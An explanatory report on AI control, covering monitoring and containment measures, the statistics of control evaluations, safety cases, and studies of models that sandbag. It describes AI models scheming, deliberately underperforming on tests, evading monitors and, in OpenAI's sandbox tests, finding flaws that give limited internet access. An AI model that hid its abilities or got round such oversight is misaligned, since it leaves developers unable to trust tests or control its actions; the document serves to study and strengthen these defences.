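# How Capable Can an Untrusted AI Model Become Before Control Measures Stop Working?

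## What is AI control, and what would count as its upper limit?

AI control is the branch of AI safety that tries to prevent serious harm from an AI model even if the model is trying to cause it. Typically, software monitors what the model does, people investigate whatever seems odd, and the model has no access to things it could misuse. A developer who practises control supposes that the model's intentions might be bad and asks whether the safeguards would hold anyway. *ControlConf 2026* (2026), an account of a conference that the research organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research hosted in April 2026, applies the same test to any safeguard by asking whether it would still work against a model actively trying to subvert it.

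Developers already use measures of this kind, because models now take actions as well as answer questions. Models that carry out long tasks with software tools, called "agents", write and run code inside the firms that build them. According to *ControlConf 2026*, by the spring of 2026 OpenAI was using other models to monitor the traffic of its internal coding agents, and Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code had a mode in which a model decides whether to allow each action the agent proposes.

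AI control is meant to prevent a harm usually called "loss of control". The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, uses the phrase for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, which might happen if they could evade oversight and carry out long-term plans. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reasonably objects that the literature on losing control rarely defines what having it would mean. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes loss of control as the point at which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. AI control doesn't require that much prediction or steering. If a model in a sealed room behaves unpredictably but hurts nobody, the control measures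 around it are working even though its developers can't steer it.

### What a model wants and what it can do

Alignment, the other main approach to the same danger, tries to shape what a model wants. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that teaches courses on AI safety, explains that aligned AIs do not want to harm people, while controlled AIs cannot, even if they want to. Most firms combine similar approaches when they look for an honest bookkeeper but also arrange their accounts so that a dishonest one could not steal much. An entry that Ben Pace wrote for the Alignment Forum, a website for technical safety research, quotes a passage that likewise treats alignment and control as separate lines of defence against "schemers", models that hide their real aims behind cooperative behaviour.

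Uuk and colleagues consider a system aligned with its developers if it robustly pursues the objectives the developers intend. Such alignment is sufficient for control but not necessary, since safety measures might also contain a system with the wrong objectives. Uuk and colleagues add in a footnote that whether safety measures suffice depends on how capable the contained system is, and that researchers dispute whether any measures could suffice for a highly capable one.

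That dependence is why control has an upper limit to look for. An honest bookkeeper who gets cleverer is still honest. (Whether a model's honesty would survive the training that makes it cleverer is a hard problem, but one for alignment rather than control.) But the same accounting rules that stopped a mediocre thief may not stop an excellent one.

One reason to work on control is that nobody can yet read a model's intentions with confidence. A model could behave well throughout training and testing while holding other aims, so good behaviour is weak evidence of good intentions. Control researchers instead ask whether the model could defeat a particular safeguard, which *ControlConf 2026* calls empirically easier to answer than a question about motives. The other reason is pessimism about solving alignment in time. *Buck Shlegeris on controlling AI that wants to take over* (Wiblin, 2025),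 an interview with one of the field's founders, presents control as a backup for the likely case in which superhuman systems arrive before anyone has solved alignment.

### The people and models involved, and the measures

An untrusted model is one that is capable enough to cause serious harm and whose good intentions nobody has established. It may be plotting or well-intentioned, but the developer cannot tell which. Control researchers usually plan for a model that is plotting, and in the worst case for one whose many running copies all cooperate towards a long-term goal. Models that aren't plotting can also do damage. At the April conference, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research described "fitness seekers", AIs that care mostly about scoring well on their current task and might therefore do sloppy work wherever checking is hard.

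A trusted model is one that its developer judges safe to rely on, usually because it is too weak to scheme effectively. When it monitors an untrusted model, it therefore starts out as the less capable of the two. This difference in ability, the capability gap, widens if untrusted models improve faster than the models weak enough to trust.

Four kinds of measure recur throughout the subject, and the bookkeeper can illustrate all of them.

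- Monitoring means checking a model's actions, and sometimes its reasoning, for signs of harm, so that someone can step in before the harm is done. The owner reads the ledger.
- Trusted editing means having a trusted model correct an untrusted model's suspicious output before anyone uses it. The purpose is to keep most of the value of the stronger model's work. An old clerk, slower but reliable, rewrites the entries that look wrong.
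- Resampling means asking the model for another answer when the first looks suspicious, then comparing the two or replacing the first. A model that wants to do harm would have to try it again, consistently, at the risk of exposure. The owner asks the bookkeeper to do the page over.
- Restricted affordances are limits on what a model can reach or do, such as no internet access, and they cap the damage from anything the other measures miss. The bookkeeper never gets the key to the safe.

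Monitoring is the broadest of these. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than a hundred contributors from companies, governments and universities, says a monitor can watch a system's inputs, outputs, internal workings and "chain of thought" (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). It also notes that a written chain of thought does not always reflect how the model reached its decision.

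Developers have already begun to move away from using weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger, untrusted ones. The models that monitor OpenAI's coding agents are frontier models, among the most capable in existence, and can hardly be called too weak to scheme. The Singapore document points out that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, though nobody has verified that the overseers are aligned. A more capable monitor narrows the capability gap, but the developer then has to ask whether the monitor itself can be trusted.

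### From Bostrom's boxes to control research

In *Superintelligence* (2014), written before today's AI systems existed, the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the ways of avoiding disaster from advanced AI into capability control, which limits what an AI can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it wants. EA Forum's *Capability control method* lists boxing, incentive methods, stunting and tripwires as forms of capability control. Boxing minimises the AI's contact with the outside world. Incentive methods arrange its surroundings so that cooperation serves its own ends, and stunting limits its abilities or its information. A tripwire is a test, run without the AI's knowledge, that leads to a shutdown if the AI crosses some boundary. Restricted affordances are a form of boxing, and monitoring serves some of the same purposes as a tripwire.

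John Danaher, writing for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, explains that Bostrom thought either set of methods had to be in place before an AI became superintelligent, because afterwards it might have a decisive advantage over people and be impossible to constrain.

Control research in its present form began in December 2023 with a paper by Greenblatt and colleagues. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites that paper on using a combination of people and weaker, relatively trusted systems to monitor smarter, untrusted ones. The paper addressed nearer-term systems than Bostrom did. The passage that Pace quotes claims that AI companies need no fundamental research breakthrough to control "early transformatively useful AIs", and the interview with Shlegeris likewise stresses AIs near human level that do research work. Failure against a superintelligence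 would therefore not refute control research as its founders conceived it. How far beyond near-human level the measures would still work remains an open question.

### Superhuman at what?

That phrase is imprecise because no model has a single level of capability across all tasks. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, but they don't need control measures. They are narrowly superhuman, meaning better than people at one thing. General superhuman ability means outperforming people at nearly everything that matters, which is roughly what Bostrom meant by superintelligence.

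Control can come under strain long before models are broadly capable. A model needs only the skills relevant to getting past its safeguards, such as finding flaws in software or predicting what a monitor will notice, and may be worse than an average office worker at everything else. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports in its executive summary that models have outperformed experts with doctorates on some benchmarks of potentially dangerous biology and chemistry, and that new models have raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000 percent. The number found also depends on how hard people looked, and neither result measures a model's ability to defeat its own overseers. But the results do show that a model below human level overall is not necessarily weak in the areas where a safeguard relies on it being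 weak.

Uneven abilities might also help the defenders. *Superintelligence 13*, a set of notes from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, asks whether they make an AI easier or harder to stunt by the right amount, but doesn't answer. The answer probably depends on the job. A model that designs proteins has little need to be good at breaking into computers, so its developer could in principle withhold that skill. This would be harder with a coding agent, because many of the skills that make it useful for securing software would also help it attack software.

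### Three ways to run out

How capable a model can become before control stops working depends on what "stops working" means, and it can mean at least three things.

The simplest limit is the failure limit, which a model reaches when it can cause serious harm despite the control measures, often enough that the risk exceeds what the developer can accept. In the firm, the bookkeeper has become so much better at accounting than the owner that the bookkeeper can take money through entries the owner reads and approves. The ledger checks still happen every Friday, but they no longer catch anything that matters. This kind of failure comes in degrees, since a monitor that misses one attempt in a thousand may be adequate where a single success would be a nuisance but useless where it would be a catastrophe. It can also happen before superintelligence. At the April conference, Asa Cooper Stickland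 of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that some attacks already beat strong monitors. The rest of this report describes attack results by how often the safeguards held, not by the methods used.

A developer can also lose the ability to tell whether its control measures work. Suppose the firm's auditor has given the books a clean report every year, but has only ever caught clumsy frauds. Once the bookkeeper is skilled enough, a clean report fits an honest bookkeeper and a brilliant thief equally well. The rules may still be preventing theft, but nobody can tell. This is the evidence limit, and it is in some ways the worst of the three because a developer can pass it without any visible change. A control evaluation, in which people or models play the hostile model and try to get past the safeguards, provides little evidence if the players are much less capable than the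 model itself.

The evidence already appears thin. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 empirical studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception and autonomous replication (a system copying itself without help). None of the studies earned a high grade for external validity, the degree to which a finding carries over from the laboratory to real use. For the most dangerous properties, a high grade may be structurally out of reach for responsible researchers, a limit Uuk and colleagues call a ceiling on feasible evidence. They examined studies of whether models have dangerous properties, but the same obstacle applies to testing whether safeguards hold, because a realistic test of a safeguard against catastrophe would risk causing the catastrophe, and no responsible person would run it.

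Tests are also less reliable if the model can recognise them, because it might sandbag, which means deliberately performing below its ability. The sources disagree on how advanced this problem is. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* said in July 2026 that models can now often detect testing, which makes the results less trustworthy. Uuk and colleagues found that the evidence tilts slightly against models having situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in. Dates and definitions probably explain much of the disagreement. Their studies covered systems released up to mid-2025, and situational awareness is broader than noticing a test. They also say that, of the properties they assessed, this is the one where the verdict depends most on how the studies are scored. The Singapore Consensus is more recent, so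 it is the better guide to whether current models can detect tests.

Control measures reach the last limit, the cost limit, when they hold only because they make the model too expensive, too slow or too restricted to be worth using. Suppose the owner takes back the passwords and enters every payment personally. No money can go missing, but the owner is now doing the bookkeeping while still paying a bookkeeper. According to the reading-group notes, Bostrom warned that an AI in a box still has to interact with the world to be useful, and that it may be hard to stunt an AI enough for safety while leaving it useful. The notes also suggest that boxing, stunting and tripwires only stall a superintelligence, which an unconstrained rival would overtake as soon as another developer was less careful. They add that this may be too pessimistic, since a restrained AI might be almost as useful as a free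 one, or useful enough to help reach a safer position.

The cost limit depends at least as much on people as on models. One talk at the April conference presented the hypothesis that AI companies' reluctance to give up capability for safety is holding the field back, rather than a shortage of techniques. Control researchers have largely designed around that reluctance. The interview with Shlegeris, for example, presents cheap, practical safeguards as a response to companies that will not accept long delays or heavy security costs. If the hypothesis is right, a company under pressure from competitors could reach its cost limit with a model that a more patient company could easily control.

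The limits also affect one another. A developer who fears failure can add checks or restrict the model's access, which raises the failure limit but lowers the cost limit. In the extreme case, a developer can control any model by never running it. A developer who can no longer measure how well the safeguards work also has no good way to choose how many to use. Unable to tell good behavior from well-hidden misbehavior, the developer will either use too many checks or, more likely, drop checks that never seem to find anything.

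## What does a control evaluation have to assume?

To run a control evaluation, a developer copies the setting in which an untrusted model will work, including its monitors and access limits. A red team then plays the part of a hostile model and repeatedly tries to cause a harm that the developer specified in advance. If few enough attempts get past the safeguards, the developer deploys the real model.

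Getting from the count to that decision takes an argument with three premises:

1. The red team is at least as good at causing harm as the model.
2. The test resembles real use.
3. The failure rate in the test is tolerable when added up over everything the model will do.
4. Therefore, the developer may use the model.

The trouble is that any of the premises can be false while the test results look exactly the same.

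### The skill of the red team

A red team weaker than the model can show that a safeguard is inadequate, but not that it is adequate. Similarly, if a firm tests its accounting rules by asking a junior clerk to try stealing from it, and the clerk fails, the firm learns only that the rules stop junior clerks. The safeguard's real failure rate against the model may be higher than the rate measured against the red team, and the developer can't tell how much higher.

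A red team far stronger than the model causes a milder problem. The developer pays for protection against attacks the model couldn't carry out, and may reach its cost limit early.

A control evaluation has to assume that the red team can match the model, but only at getting past the particular safeguards being tested. People can bring advantages that the model may lack, such as a full description of the monitor or several weeks to plan a single attack. It is harder to say whether such advantages are enough once models outperform people.

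The obvious way to match the model's skill is to have the model play itself, but this works only if it tries its hardest. In 2024 Anthropic published sketches of the arguments a developer might make for the safety of a model with dangerous abilities. The sketches assume that the developer can no longer rule out the model sabotaging its own tests. Anthropic called this a recursive challenge, because the model could also sabotage the evaluations that would normally measure such abilities. The precautions listed in the sketches include reading the transcripts of failed tasks to check that the model made a real attempt, training it on the test where possible, and running the same test on models of several sizes to look for a sudden drop in performance as size increases. These would probably catch clumsy sandbagging, but it would be harder to spot if models of every size held back a little.

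In one of the sketches, testers go further by adjusting the model's internal representations so that it classifies the test as unmonitored use. They then compare its score with the score it gets when they have made it classify the situation as a test with high confidence. A higher score in the first condition would suggest sandbagging. This would be a very good check if it worked, but the results in the sketch are all hypothetical.

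OpenAI already uses its strongest models as attackers. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes teams of these models continuously trying to reach the live internet from inside the company's research systems, or to contact other agents they are supposed to be isolated from. This addresses the problem of testing controls with an attacker weaker than the model they must contain, provided the attacking models are really trying.

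### The realism of the test

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) acknowledges that evaluation conditions will never perfectly match those of actual use. The company learned this from a model built to work alone for long periods. During limited internal use, staff saw failures that the existing evaluations had not captured, and the company paused access. The evaluations missed these failures partly because of task length. Over a long task, every step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved. A control evaluation made up of short tasks would miss that danger, however skilled the red team.

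If the test doesn't resemble real use, the measured failure rate could be too high or too low for real use. There are reasons to expect it to be too low. Reviewers in a test know that attacks are coming, and perhaps one session in ten contains one. In real use they might read honest sessions for a year, with false alarms every day, before an attack appears. A test in which they can investigate every alarm is also weak evidence about a workplace in which they have time for only one in fifty.

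Settings also change after the test. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the developer builds in a buffer for a year of expected improvement in the prompts and software around the model, and for a limited amount of further training. Once changes exceed the buffer, the old argument expires and the developer has to make a new one. This is sensible, but it relies on a forecast of how fast the model will improve.

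OpenAI deals with imperfect tests by starting with limited, monitored use, keeping the ability to pause or roll back, and using new failures to improve the tests. This works well for failures that a company can notice and survive. It is much less reassuring for catastrophes, because the first failure that exposes the problem may leave no chance to fix it.

### The failure rate, added up

Suppose the red team makes 1,000 attempts and the safeguards stop every one. The developer can't conclude that the failure rate is zero, because safeguards that fail once in 2,000 attempts would get through a test of this length more often than not. The developer can, however, rule out high failure rates. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of a completely clean run is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 1,000 times. Setting that chance at 5% gives

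$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.003.$$

The 95% upper bound is therefore about 0.3% per attempt. At any higher rate, a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. (A handy shortcut is to divide three by the number of clean trials.)

A rate of 0.3% sounds small. But suppose the model makes 500 independent attempts once it is in use. The chance that at least one succeeds is

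$$1-(1-0.003)^{500} \approx 0.78.$$

The 78% is an upper bound, not a forecast, because it assumes the highest failure rate that the test can't rule out at that level of confidence. A developer could instead start by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then update on the 1,000 clean trials. The chance that at least one of the 500 attempts succeeds would then be about one in three. That is much lower than 78%, but few people would accept such a risk if their lives were at stake.

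A developer can also run the same calculation in reverse, starting with the total risk it will accept, to find how many clean trials it needs. The table assumes 500 real attempts and the same 95% confidence.

| Acceptable chance of at least one success | Highest allowable rate per attempt | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 720 | 2,200 |
| 10% | 1 in 4,700 | 14,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 50,000 | 150,000 |
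| 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 | 1.5 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 5 billion | 15 billion |

Showing that the total is at most 1% therefore takes about 150,000 clean trials, or 300 for every real attempt. If one trial goes wrong, the number rises to about 236,000. The last row uses a limit that Buhl and colleagues offer only as an illustration, which requires the probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people to be below one in ten million per year. If a model made 500 attempts a year at something that deadly, no red team could plausibly run enough realistic trials to show that the safeguards met the limit.

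Layering safeguards can reduce the number of trials needed. If two safeguards each fail less than 0.3% of the time, and their failures are independent, an attack gets past both less than once in 100,000 attempts. A couple of thousand trials would then be enough to satisfy the 1% row. But failures tend not to be independent when the attacker is capable, because whatever fools the monitor may also fool the person who reads its reports.

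Attempts within the test may not be independent either. A thousand attempts might consist of 20 ideas, each tried 50 times with small variations. If an idea either works or doesn't, the developer has only about 20 independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to about 14%. Averaging over attempts can also make the risk look too low, because a red team's thousand attempts will include many weak ones, whereas a hostile model could wait until it had a good one.

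The assumption of 500 real attempts matters just as much, and the developer has more influence over it. Only attacks count towards the 500, so a model that does ten million honest tasks and attacks once has made one attempt. Reaching 500 also requires the developer to keep using the model after catching it hundreds of times, which would be an odd policy. In one of Anthropic's sketches, the developer goes back to a weaker model if internal warning signs of harmful planning appear more than a handful of times. If a handful means five, the chance of a successful attack falls from 78% to about 1.5%, with no extra testing. This works only if staff recognise a blocked attack as an attack and act on it, and if a model running in many copies can't launch several hundred attacks before anyone reacts.

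All of these calculations assume that the red team is as good as the model. If it is weaker, running 150,000 trials instead of 1,000 gives the developer a more precise estimate of the red team's success rate, not the model's.

### The argument inside a safety case

After a control evaluation, someone still has to argue from the test result to a decision. Other industries do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Typically the developer writes it, someone else reviews it, and a board or regulator decides. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts, which fit the control argument easily: the objective is a tolerable total risk, the scope is the setting that the test copied, the evidence is the red team's results, and the argument is the set of premises that connect the evidence to the objective.

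Buhl and colleagues also put the burden of proof on the developer, so reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. In a control evaluation, this means the developer has to show that the red team was strong enough, even if nobody has shown that it was too weak.

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, work out where control belongs in a case about models that covertly pursue aims of their own. They split the risk into three factors:

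$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{can scheme}) \times P(\text{will scheme} \mid \text{can scheme}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{will scheme})$$

A developer can argue that the first factor is small because the model is too limited to scheme. Evidence of alignment would reduce the second. The third is small if the model couldn't do serious harm even without safeguards, or if control measures would stop it. Balesni and colleagues call the argument that control measures would stop it "harm control" and say that it requires extensive red-teaming. Arguments from inability are simpler, but a developer can no longer make them as its models improve, and then has to rely more on control.

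The factors multiply, so reducing one leaves more room for the others. If a developer could show that a model had at most a 10% chance of scheming, safeguards that failed 10% of the time overall would hold the total risk to 1%. Demonstrating that failure rate takes 14,000 clean trials instead of 150,000, according to the table above. But Balesni and colleagues consider the science of alignment too immature to support a core safety argument. A cautious developer therefore has to assume that the model will scheme and rely on control measures alone to limit the risk.

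They also admit that current methods would very probably produce miscalibrated probabilities, and that developers could not yet confidently satisfy many of the assumptions their arguments need. Anthropic judged that none of its own sketches fully dealt with the risk of sabotage, and it set no target for acceptable risk. So in 2024 two groups who wanted this kind of argument to work had laid out its structure but had not supplied the numbers.

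The four-line argument also depends on an unstated premise, that the developer has thought of every harm that matters. The threats that Balesni and colleagues list include a model that quietly corrupts safety research and one that plants something in its successor's training data, either of which could happen before the public has any access. A red team that makes a thousand attempts to exfiltrate a model has not tested for either threat.

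### How other industries do it

Much of the appeal of safety cases comes from their record in aviation and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), by three safety assurance researchers at the University of York, argues that AI developers who want to rely on that record must also adopt the methods behind it, and that they have mostly adopted just the name. The paper traces the formal safety case back to the British nuclear industry in 1965. In such industries it is a "through-life" document, which engineers begin when they start designing the system and maintain until the system is taken out of service.

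Their main complaint is that AI safety cases tend to start from a finished model, arguing that it is safe because its developer tested it and found nothing wrong. Aerospace engineers also run tests, such as checking what a bird strike does to a propeller. But they justify an aircraft chiefly by the decisions they made throughout its design to reduce the chance of harm, and treat the fact that it didn't crash during testing as only one piece of evidence.

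Engineers keep a log of hazards and try to eliminate each one, or reduce its likelihood or severity if they can't. Formal standards set "safety integrity levels", which specify how much a safety function must reduce risk. A named risk owner is responsible for any remaining risk and, in Britain, must reduce it until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Buhl and colleagues note that in nuclear power and several other industries, a regulator must approve the safety case before anyone gets a licence to build or operate the facility.

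Feakins and colleagues see a partial analogue of integrity levels in the capability levels that AI companies set for themselves, but there are no industry-wide standards behind them. Developers also haven't settled which hazardous events a safety case should cover.

This criticism applies to control evaluations, since they test a more or less finished system. A control researcher could reply that careful development proves little about a model that may be deceiving its developers, which is why people test the safeguards. Both sides have a point, and the three-factor formula can use both kinds of evidence. How a developer trained a model helps in estimating whether it will scheme, and a control evaluation helps in estimating what happens if it does.

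The deeper difference between a reactor and a hostile model is that the model will look for conditions that the test left out. Engineers can estimate how often a reactor's valves fail because valves don't choose when to fail. A control case has to be both a safety case and a security case. Feakins and colleagues observe that these have historically been separate fields, and that moving from one to the other brings practical difficulties. They also expect many of the quantitative methods of safety engineering to be hard to apply to frontier AI.

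Safety cases are imperfect in the older industries too. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a case that merely rubber-stamps a decision already made. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but that there is little empirical evidence either way, and that critics think they give false assurance. According to Feakins and colleagues, Greenblatt, who co-wrote the 2023 control paper, objects that safety cases have bad effects on how developers reason, and that developers would do better to concentrate on collecting evidence.

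### OpenAI's guidelines

In September 2026 OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which gives guidelines for safety cases during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for scoring well. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation in place before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this documentation would amount to a full safety case, but for now the company treats that as an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that it is hard to make safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power when each new level of capability brings new complexity.

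Several of the guidelines address the assumptions behind a control evaluation. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI wants developers to attack their own sandboxes (the sealed environments in which models train) with versions of the model taken from frontier training runs, which gives the red team close to the skill of the model it represents. Under the guidelines, developers should also track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds beyond which that recognition blocks further progress. Live monitors should have high recall, so that they miss few harmful actions. The recall needed depends on the kind of arithmetic above. The guidelines don't cover deployment inside or outside the company, so a safety case that followed them would still leave out most of a model's use.

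*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese journalist 卜, reports that the rules also require a colleague of the team that wrote the safety case to write a dissenting report, which looks for weaknesses in the case and independently estimates the risk. The training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company should have a plan ready to pause every affected run. This is close to the living document that safety engineers ask for, and compulsory dissent is a decent remedy for paper safety if the dissenters have nothing to fear. The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubted that all this would be enough but thought that, fully implemented, it would be "miles ahead of where we are today".

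By November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced, and it required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage of development. It also said that it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it relied heavily on sandboxes and other security measures. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that by December OpenAI's leaders wanted all developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crossed a set capability threshold.

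Outsiders have begun to check some of the claims. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. One is Apollo Research, where Balesni and Hobbhahn worked when they wrote their paper on scheming. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that a team of six from Apollo will spend four months testing OpenAI's claims. Two of these claims are close to the premises of a control evaluation. The first is that strong red-teaming does not draw out attempts at subversion, and the second is that monitors could detect the reasoning behind any such attempt. thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but complained that they had less than the employee-level access Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, but Apollo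 may not publish anything it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

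## Can a red team stand in for a model that outperforms people?

A control evaluation needs an attacker at least as good as the untrusted model. The developer could use human experts, a weaker model helped by people, the untrusted model itself, or a stronger model.

A good stand-in has to be skilled enough to find the attacks the model would find, and it has to try its hardest to find them. A developer can be fairly sure that its own security staff are trying, but they may not be skilled enough. The model itself has the skill, but it might hold back, since the developer is running the test because it doesn't know whether it can trust the model.

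A red team only has to match the model at getting past the safeguards. Experts with full information about the safeguards and plenty of time may be able to do that, even if the model outperforms them at other tasks.

### Human experts

OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes the company's earliest red teaming as mostly manual. OpenAI brought in outside experts to test an image generator in 2022, and later chose testers for their knowledge of fields such as cybersecurity, the natural sciences or regional politics.

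Human experts can stand in for a model that is no better than they are at the skills an attack requires. They can also stand in for a much better model if the safeguard is simple enough. A ten-year-old can stand in for the best possible player of noughts and crosses, because a ten-year-old can play it perfectly, but no grandmaster can stand in for a chess program. Unplugging a computer from the network is more like noughts and crosses, since experts can check nearly every way around it. A monitor that reads thousands of lines of code and decides whether they look suspicious is more like chess, where a stronger player can find moves that experts miss.

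Models can already be far better than people at attacking other models. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) describes how OpenAI took a model that had not been trained to hack and had it attack other models over many rounds, while those models learned to defend themselves. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*, the resulting attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded in 84% of test scenarios, against 13% for human red teamers. If OpenAI had relied on the human red teamers, it would have counted 87% of the scenarios as safe, although GPT-Red failed in only 16%.

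These are OpenAI's own figures, and they mostly concern prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in text that a model will read. A model trying to evade its own monitors faces a different problem, so the figures don't apply to control. But they show how wrong a developer can be about a safeguard even after competent people have tested it.

Part of the difference may be persistence. Dylan Hunn, one of GPT-Red's creators, told MIT Technology Review that once GPT-Red has found an attack, it is extremely persistent in working on it. A company could pursue attacks more persistently by hiring more human testers. But the researchers also say GPT-Red came up with types of attack that nobody had seen before, and it is less clear that extra staff would make up for that.

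### A weaker model with people helping

A model too weak to scheme is also too weak to hold back cleverly, so a developer can trust it to try to find attacks. People can then supply what it lacks. OpenAI described such a division of labour in 2024, with people contributing diverse ideas and automated methods producing many attacks.

Good tools and careful instructions can raise a model's performance a great deal. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers test AI, cites a 2024 finding by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR found that performance on certain agent tasks varied much more with elicitation (how testers get a model to show its full ability) than with model version. An older model with this help might therefore attack better than a newer one without it.

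The untrusted model will have help too. A coding agent in real use comes with good tools and instructions that people have spent months improving. Whatever helps the weaker model in the test will probably also help the stronger one in use, so it closes the gap between them only to the extent that the stronger model has to do without it.

A team of people and a weaker model may also lack an ability that the stronger model has. Suppose an attack takes 100 steps, and an odd choice at step 12 makes step 80 possible. People could propose ideas and the weaker model could try thousands of variations, yet neither might keep track of enough of the plan to see why step 12 matters. The team would then truthfully report that it had searched hard and found nothing, even though the attack exists.

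### The model itself

If the developer uses a copy of the untrusted model as the attacker, the two have equal ability because they are the same program with the same training. They stay matched as the developer builds better models, since a copy of each new model can play the attacker.

OpenAI tests its containment with teams of its strongest models, and it had results from these tests by October 2026. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company had reduced the connections through which models in training might reach the internet, but kept some for purposes such as logging. It then spent a vast amount of computing power on agents that looked for weaknesses. They found flaws in almost all the remaining services, and each flaw gave them some limited form of internet access.

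Those findings are valuable whether or not the agents were trustworthy, because a successful attack is itself evidence of a weakness. But if the agents had found nothing, OpenAI would have needed to know how hard they had looked.

A hostile model asked to attack the safeguards that will later constrain it has a good reason to hold back, because the developer will keep using safeguards that seem to work. A well-meaning model would presumably try its best, so the test is most reliable for the models that need safeguards least. Balesni and colleagues give a similar example for capability tests, in which a system with very dangerous hacking skills deliberately underperforms and the developer classes it as a medium risk.

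A model can also underperform without any bad intentions. Its safety training may lead it to refuse to attack or to attack half-heartedly, or the testers may have given it poor instructions or the wrong tools. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists full elicitation among developers' stated intentions, so that they don't underestimate their models. But it is hard for developers to know when they have achieved this, because a model that fails at a task might have succeeded with an instruction nobody tried.

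### Recovering a hidden ability

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) studied this by building models with hidden abilities that they could measure. They trained each model to answer well only when the question came with a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Then they tried to recover the hidden ability without the password by fine-tuning the model (training it further, usually on a small set of examples). They could always add the password afterwards to see the model's full performance.

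The main tasks were writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code, and answering multiple-choice questions. Each task had between about 3,700 and 15,400 problems. The locked models were small even by 2024 standards, with around seven billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). In most of the tasks, they imitated a model with one billion parameters.

On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, while the multiple-choice task took a few hundred demonstrations. Training on one locked subject usually unlocked others too, even when each had its own password. In case locks added later were unusually shallow, the researchers also trained some small models on a toy task with the lock present from the start. Fine-tuning unlocked those models too, but it took two to four times as much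 data.

But the demonstrations had to be good. When they came from a weaker model that was often wrong, the locked model improved but usually stopped well short of its full ability, no matter how many demonstrations it was trained on. This is a serious problem for red-teaming a model that outperforms people, because a demonstration would be an example of a successful attack, and the developer wants to know about attacks that no person could demonstrate. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable when a model's hidden abilities exceed those of its human demonstrators.

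They also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations as long as someone can recognise a good answer. That should suit a red team, because the developer built the test and can see whether an attack got through. It recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and in explaining mistakes. It did much worse in mathematics, where the weak model was so bad that the locked models imitating it rarely produced a correct answer to reward. A red team could have the same problem when safeguards are good, because a model that is holding back might get through only once in 100,000 attempts, leaving almost nothing for training to reinforce.

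More recently, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can tell that a model is sandbagging. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose, and a second team tried to identify those two. After 160 person-hours without being allowed to train the models, the second team had classified one of the five correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train them, it classified two correctly, still slightly fewer than the 2.5 expected from random guessing.

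Even so, training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every sandbagging model. It also improved some honest models, so improvement was poor evidence that a model had been sandbagging. That limitation matters little to a developer preparing a red team, who wants an attacker at full strength and has little need to know whether it was holding back before.

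The demonstrations had to come from the right task. Taylor and colleagues found that examples from tasks where a model was performing honestly didn't restore its performance elsewhere. Greenblatt and colleagues had seen something similar in 2024, when training on a subject that had never been locked did little to unlock the others. A developer who wants a model's best attacks therefore needs to train it on examples of attacks rather than on ordinary programming.

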